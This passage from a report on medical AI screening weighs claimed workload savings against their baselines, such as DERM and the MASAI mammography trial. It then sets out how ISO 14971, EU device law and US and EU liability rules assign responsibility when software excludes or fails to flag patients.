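The 9% increase and the 23% reduction are both measured against ordinary teledermatology. A different baseline can make the same software look much better. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary of a government-commissioned evaluation at four NHS sites, says that DERM saves 2,600 dermatologist appointments a year in an average hospital trust. The evaluation's cost-benefit model assumes that the trust gets 4,320 referrals a year, so the saving equals 60% of referrals, a far larger share than DERM discharged in any of the studies above. But the model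 compares each option with a service in which every patient sees a dermatologist in person, so much of the saving may come from using photographs, which a hospital can do without AI.

The same summary reports that dermatologists spent 42% less time reviewing images with DERM than with traditional teledermatology, which is the more useful comparison for a hospital that already uses photographs. But the evaluators could not get detailed data from before DERM arrived, and staff who described the new service as transformational could not say how much of the change was due to the AI. In the model, the estimated return was £1.70 for every £1 spent on DERM as the hospitals used it, and £2 without the second check. The potential return on teledermatology alone was £2.50, although the evaluators warn that their data made ordinary teledermatology look better than it typically is.

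Ordinary teledermatology also excludes some patients. Skin Analytics' economic model assumes that 90% of patients are eligible for it, compared with 81% for DERM. When a hospital adds DERM to an existing teledermatology service, the new exclusions are therefore only the difference of nine percentage points.

Some of the appointments that the urgent clinic records as saved may also move to another clinic. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients whom DERM clears of cancer still have a skin condition that needs treatment. A dermatologist might have diagnosed it at the first appointment, but with DERM the patient may join the non-urgent queue instead.

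NICE last reviewed its guidance page in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged. It still lists DERM's effect on workload and the proportion of lesions that are eligible as essential missing evidence in its plan for further research. Hospitals can start collecting both on the first day by recording every referral, including those that never reach the software.

### Where large savings survived

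Trials of AI in breast screening found large reductions in radiologists' workload without excluding difficult patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, whose first results Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to this routine or to screening in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest. The trial included women with a history of breast cancer or a moderate hereditary risk, whom a more cautious developer might have excluded.

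Radiologists made 46,345 readings for 39,996 women with the software and 83,231 for 40,024 women without it, a reduction of 44%. They found 244 cancers with the software and 203 without it. Cancers that appear between screening rounds may be ones the radiologists missed. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the reduction in readings doesn't seem to have come from overlooking disease.

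A human read every mammogram in the trial, so the formula would give a saving of zero if it counted whole cases. The work has to be counted in readings instead, which fell from an average of 2.08 per woman to 1.16, close to the minimum of one. The proportion of time saved could be smaller, because radiologists may spend longer on mammograms that the software has marked as high risk.

Exclusions do less damage here because screening an excluded woman takes no more resources than before, whereas a patient in Thailand whose image was rejected required more. In a second Swedish study, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), software replaced one of the two radiologists. The study left out women with breast implants, and 55,581 of the 58,344 women screened (95%) took part. The radiologist and the software together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. If the remaining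 5% of women still get two readings, the number of readings falls by about 48% instead of 50%.

These savings are possible only where two radiologists would otherwise read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the MASAI routine would add readings for high-risk women without removing any for the rest.

Outside medicine, the US Postal Service has used machines to read addresses for decades. When a machine can't read an envelope, it sends a picture to a worker at a remote centre, who types in the address. In *Where Mail With Illegible Addresses Goes to Be Read*, Nixon (2013) reported in the *New York Times* that the service once had 55 such centres and was about to close all but one. The envelopes that still needed a worker had become much harder to read.

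The machines still saved labor because so few envelopes were left for workers to read. If machines read 98% of addresses and each of the rest takes a worker three times as long as the average address used to, total worker time still falls by 94%. If machines read only 60% and the rest are just as slow to read, workers spend 20% more time than they did before the machines arrived.

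## Settling who carries the remaining risk

Exclusions and abstention rules cannot prevent every injury. When one happens, the maker, the clinic, an insurer or the patient bears the cost, depending partly on how the maker tried to keep the system within its domain of use.

### The order in which makers should reduce risk

Medical-device makers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which also covers software sold as a medical device (ISO, 2019). In this standard, risk, including residual risk, combines the probability of a harm with its severity (MedDeviceGuide, *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*).

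The maker first looks for a design in which the dangerous situation can't arise. If there is none, it builds in protective measures, as Trevino describes, and informs users last. The EU's device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sets the same order and puts contraindications in the last step, alongside warnings and training. Because EU law requires risks to be as low as possible, a maker can't just pick the cheapest step, and the British standards body advises makers to apply the options cumulatively (BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019)).

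Suppose an eye-screening product has never been tested on retinas with laser scars. It serves 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have had laser treatment. If the only safeguard is a line on the label, suppose clinics still test 40 of the 200, and one in 20 of those loses sight because the software missed disease, which makes two injuries a year. If an on-screen question cuts the 40 to four, the rate falls to one injury every five years. A version that read scarred retinas as well as a specialist would make the exclusion unnecessary. The label is the cheapest measure and also the weakest, as cisapride's warnings showed.

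RAPS reports that, under the 2019 edition of the standard, the maker discloses the remaining risks after judging the overall residual risk acceptable. The clinic then knows about those risks but has to deal with them itself.

An exclusion also affects the start of the process. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that the maker begins by stating the intended use, including the groups on which it tested the system. Makers must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, because a maker that considered only intended patients could drop the 200 from its calculations without making any of them safer. After a product goes on sale, makers monitor for off-label use, and if it happens they have to check again whether the risk is acceptable.

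Language models make this harder. Onitiu and colleagues imagine a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess, that single request is outside the tool's intended use, but the model may well answer it.

### One missed diagnosis under three designs

Suppose a man with diabetes had laser treatment five years ago, so the eye-screening label excludes him. An assistant at his doctor's office photographs his eyes anyway. The software misses new disease, the office tells him to come back in 12 months, and after eight months he loses most of the sight in one eye. The maker could have designed the product in three ways:

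- *Label only.* The exclusion appears in the manual, which the assistant has not read.
- *Bypassed block.* The software asked about earlier treatment. The assistant answered "yes", got no result and changed the answer to "no".
- *Failed abstention.* The maker advertises that the software recognises laser scars and gives no result. It did not recognise his.

The table lists the most likely outcomes if he can show that a prompt referral would have saved his sight. These are predictions rather than settled law.

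| Design | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU under the new product liability rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | The clinic or doctor. The maker too, if its warning was unclear or did not reach the right people | The maker, if the public could expect more than a label. The clinic too, if it was negligent |
| Bypassed block | The clinic. The maker too, if it knew that bypassing was common and did nothing | The clinic. The maker too, if the block was so weak that the product was defective |
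| Failed abstention | The maker and the clinic, in shares that depend on what the maker promised | The maker, if the failure amounts to a defect. The clinic too, if it ignored the label |

### Liability in the United States

Off-label use is legal, but *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that doctors who choose it must know the product well and have sound evidence for their decision. Otherwise they risk claims for negligence or lack of informed consent. The consent claim is weaker, because a 2021 review cited in the article found no appellate court that required doctors to tell patients a use was off-label.

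In the label-only case, the off-label use happened because the assistant hadn't read the manual. Nobody had weighed the evidence and chosen it, so the clinic has no medical reason to offer in its defence.

The maker will cite its warning as a defense, but warning the doctor may not be enough. In most states, the maker of a prescription product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), however, Washington State's supreme court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The robot's manual warned against using it for prostate removal in obese patients, but a surgeon used it on an obese man, who suffered serious complications and died four years later. The court ordered a new trial rather than awarding damages, and its ruling binds only Washington's courts. Still, its reasoning suits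 screening software well, because the clinic's managers decide who operates the software and how they are trained.

With the bypassed block, the software's log helps the maker because it records the changed answer. The same log could hurt a maker that had seen thousands of such changes and done nothing. A lawyer for the patient would argue that the maker could have used a safer design, such as one that took the answer from the patient's medical record. A similar argument succeeded against Tesla in August 2025, in a federal jury trial in Miami over a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been using Autopilot on a road for which, the plaintiffs said, Tesla had not designed it. The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and awarded about $243 million against the company, most of it as punishment. One verdict about a car doesn't settle how courts will treat medical software,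 but it shows that written instructions may not protect a maker that could have enforced them.

In the failed-abstention case, the patient's claim depends heavily on what the maker promised. A detector that catches 95% of scarred retinas will miss one in 20, so a single miss doesn't prove that anything was wrong with it. The patient has a difficult case if the maker published the 95% figure, and a much better one if the maker claimed in its brochure only that the software "detects treated eyes automatically". US courts also disagree about whether software on its own counts as a product, which affects whether he has to prove that the maker was careless.

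### Liability in the European Union

Two EU laws are changing the legal position, but as of early December 2026 neither fully applies to medical AI. The new Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024)). It covers products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 Directive still governs older ones. Older software comes under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because it then counts as a new product.

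Cooley reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone systems the Act lists and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical AI will then have to comply with both the Act and the device law. That could change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly through the device law.

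For compensation, the Product Liability Directive matters most. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. The person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take account of foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The text gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A hurried assistant who forgets to check a manual is a similar case.

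A maker can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". The label-only design is therefore risky for the maker, since a question on the screen would have taken a few seconds. The bypassed block is easier to defend, because entering a false answer to get a result is much harder to excuse than forgetting a rule. If the court still finds the product defective, the assistant's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, but the patient's own fault could, for instance if he had hidden his earlier treatment.

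Suppose the damage is €300,000 and a court finds the clinic 60% responsible. If the product was defective, the man can collect the whole sum from the maker, which may then be able to recover €180,000 from the clinic under national law. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, he would have to collect the 60% from the clinic himself, and would lose it if the clinic couldn't pay.

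The Directive also makes a failed abstention easier to prove. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the maker must disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The maker can contest all these presumptions.

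A maker can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge at the time. A written exclusion weakens that defence. A maker whose label excluded laser-treated eyes can hardly say that no one could have foreseen a problem with them, and a test on 59 diseased patients might well have revealed it.

The AI Act regulates conduct and does not itself compensate patients. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and reduce residual risk to an acceptable level. The drafting is inconsistent, because the step that requires protective measures refers only to risks from intended use, while a later paragraph calls for reducing all the risks identified. Clinics, which the Act calls deployers, will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the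 system and keep its logs. A clinic that tests excluded patients would breach the duty to follow instructions.

Patients who sue a clinic get much less help than those who sue a maker. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in suits against clinics, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. The European Parliament was still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

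### Moving the risk by contract and insurance

Makers and clinics can shift some of this risk between themselves by contract. The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnostic errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. Most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with doctors. The IDx-DR arrangement is fairer for a system that gives results without a clinician's review, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the system's mistakes.

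Such a promise may cover only on-label use. In 2020 Abràmoff, the founder of IDx-DR's maker, and two co-authors recommended that makers of autonomous systems accept liability for harm when clinics use the product properly and on-label. A contract on those terms would not cover the man with laser scars. Each exclusion on the label would then reduce the maker's obligations as well as the number of patients it serves, so a clinic should read the liability clause and the label together.

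Accepting liability also affects the price. If two patients in every 100,000 bring successful claims of $400,000 each, the expected cost is $8 a test. A vendor that disclaims liability can charge $8 less, but the clinic saves nothing if it has to pay those claims.

The new EU Directive stops a maker from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it doesn't stop the maker from arranging for a clinic to reimburse it. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its agent.

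A clinic that takes on liability needs an insurer willing to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies such as professional and directors' liability. The Verisk wording probably wouldn't affect an eye-screening classifier, which doesn't generate text or images, but the Berkley wording could. Malpractice cover is usually a separate policy, so a clinic has to check each one. If the clinic has agreed to reimburse the maker and its own insurer excludes AI, it will have to pay the claim itself.

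### Costs that never reach a court

A patient whom the software turns away has usually suffered no injury that a court would recognise, but she has to make another appointment, travel to it and perhaps lose a day's pay, and she may not go at all. In the ACCESS trial, researchers gave one group an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment and referred the other to an eye doctor. The 164 participants had diabetes and were aged 8 to 21, too young for IDx-DR's US label. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second.

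The AI flagged 25 of the 81 people it examined, and 16 of those saw an eye doctor. That is about 31 flagged and 20 seen per 100 young people. If only 22% of those 31 had attended after an ordinary referral, an eye doctor would have seen about seven. Hanhart and colleagues describe the result as a 23% increase in follow-up, which is far smaller than the trial's own figures show. Some flags were probably false alarms, and the trial was not designed to measure the software's accuracy in teenagers. But excluding an untested group clearly has a downside when the alternative is an appointment that most people miss.

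People inside the domain also make unnecessary trips to an eye doctor. Hanhart and colleagues report that at typical rates of disease, only 12% to 51% of positive screening results are correct, so 49% to 88% of the patients the software flags don't have the disease it screens for.

Clinicians also take on more risk when software leaves them with the harder cases. Suppose a doctor gets 2% of easy cases wrong and 10% of hard ones. In a year with 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, she makes 36 errors. If software takes over the easy cases and her employer fills her time with 1,000 hard ones, she makes 100. Her skill hasn't changed, but she makes nearly three times as many errors that could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. An employer or insurer that compares her with her own past record should adjust for the harder cases.

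Her skills may also decline. Hanhart and colleagues warn that trainees who rely on AI grades may never learn to notice implausible ones, but offer no measurements. The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors working without the AI found such a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, excluded patients will suffer most from it, as Feldblyum Le Blevennec feared.

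When an automated system goes wrong, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Hanhart and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sinks", for professionals who answer for AI decisions they have little control over. They add that vendors and institutions choose the systems and take most of the gains, while front-line staff and patients bear the consequences when the systems fail.

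A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits Elish's description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, and Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, but only she was convicted of a crime.

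### Honest limit or liability shield

A narrow label may honestly reflect what the maker knows. A maker with no evidence for a group shouldn't sell its product for that group, and the FDA treats promoting off-label uses as evidence of *misbranding*, a breach of US law. If makers faced liability for every exclusion they listed, they might write vaguer labels, which would leave clinics worse informed.

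The opposing view is that a narrow label lets the maker earn money from uses it officially rejects. If clinics predictably test patients the label excludes, the maker still collects its fee while the clinic takes the blame. A maker can use the same wording whether or not it wants the restriction followed, so its behaviour is better evidence of its intent than the label.

If a quarter of a clinic's diabetic patients are ineligible, a maker that takes its exclusions seriously will base the licence fee on the rest and won't charge for blocked tests. It should also be willing to accept liability for on-label results at a reasonable price, since it says it has tested those uses. A maker that disclaims even that liability gives buyers a reason to doubt its evidence, although a small company may simply be unable to find insurance.

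Enforcement is probably the most informative test, because it costs the maker sales. Almost any screening product can check a date of birth, so a maker that excludes children on paper but lets the software accept a ten-year-old has left the clinic to screen them out without a good reason. Ford and General Motors, which limit their systems to mapped highways, do better on this test than Tesla did with its warnings. Some exclusions are hard to enforce in software, so it is fair to judge a maker against what it could have checked cheaply.

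Marketing can contradict a label. A brochure that promises savings on "all your diabetic patients", for example, is hard to reconcile with a label that excludes a quarter of them. When the FDA decides what a device is intended for, it can consider advertisements, press releases, training documents and how customers use the product.

By these tests, IDx-DR's label looks mostly honest. Its maker accepts liability for the results, and the software rejects poor photographs, though the label doesn't explain many of its exclusions. A chatbot does worse if its maker says it is not for diagnosis but it still tells a user what her symptoms probably mean. The company could have the chatbot decline such questions or pass them to a clinician. If it does neither, the restriction protects the company in a lawsuit but does very little for the user.
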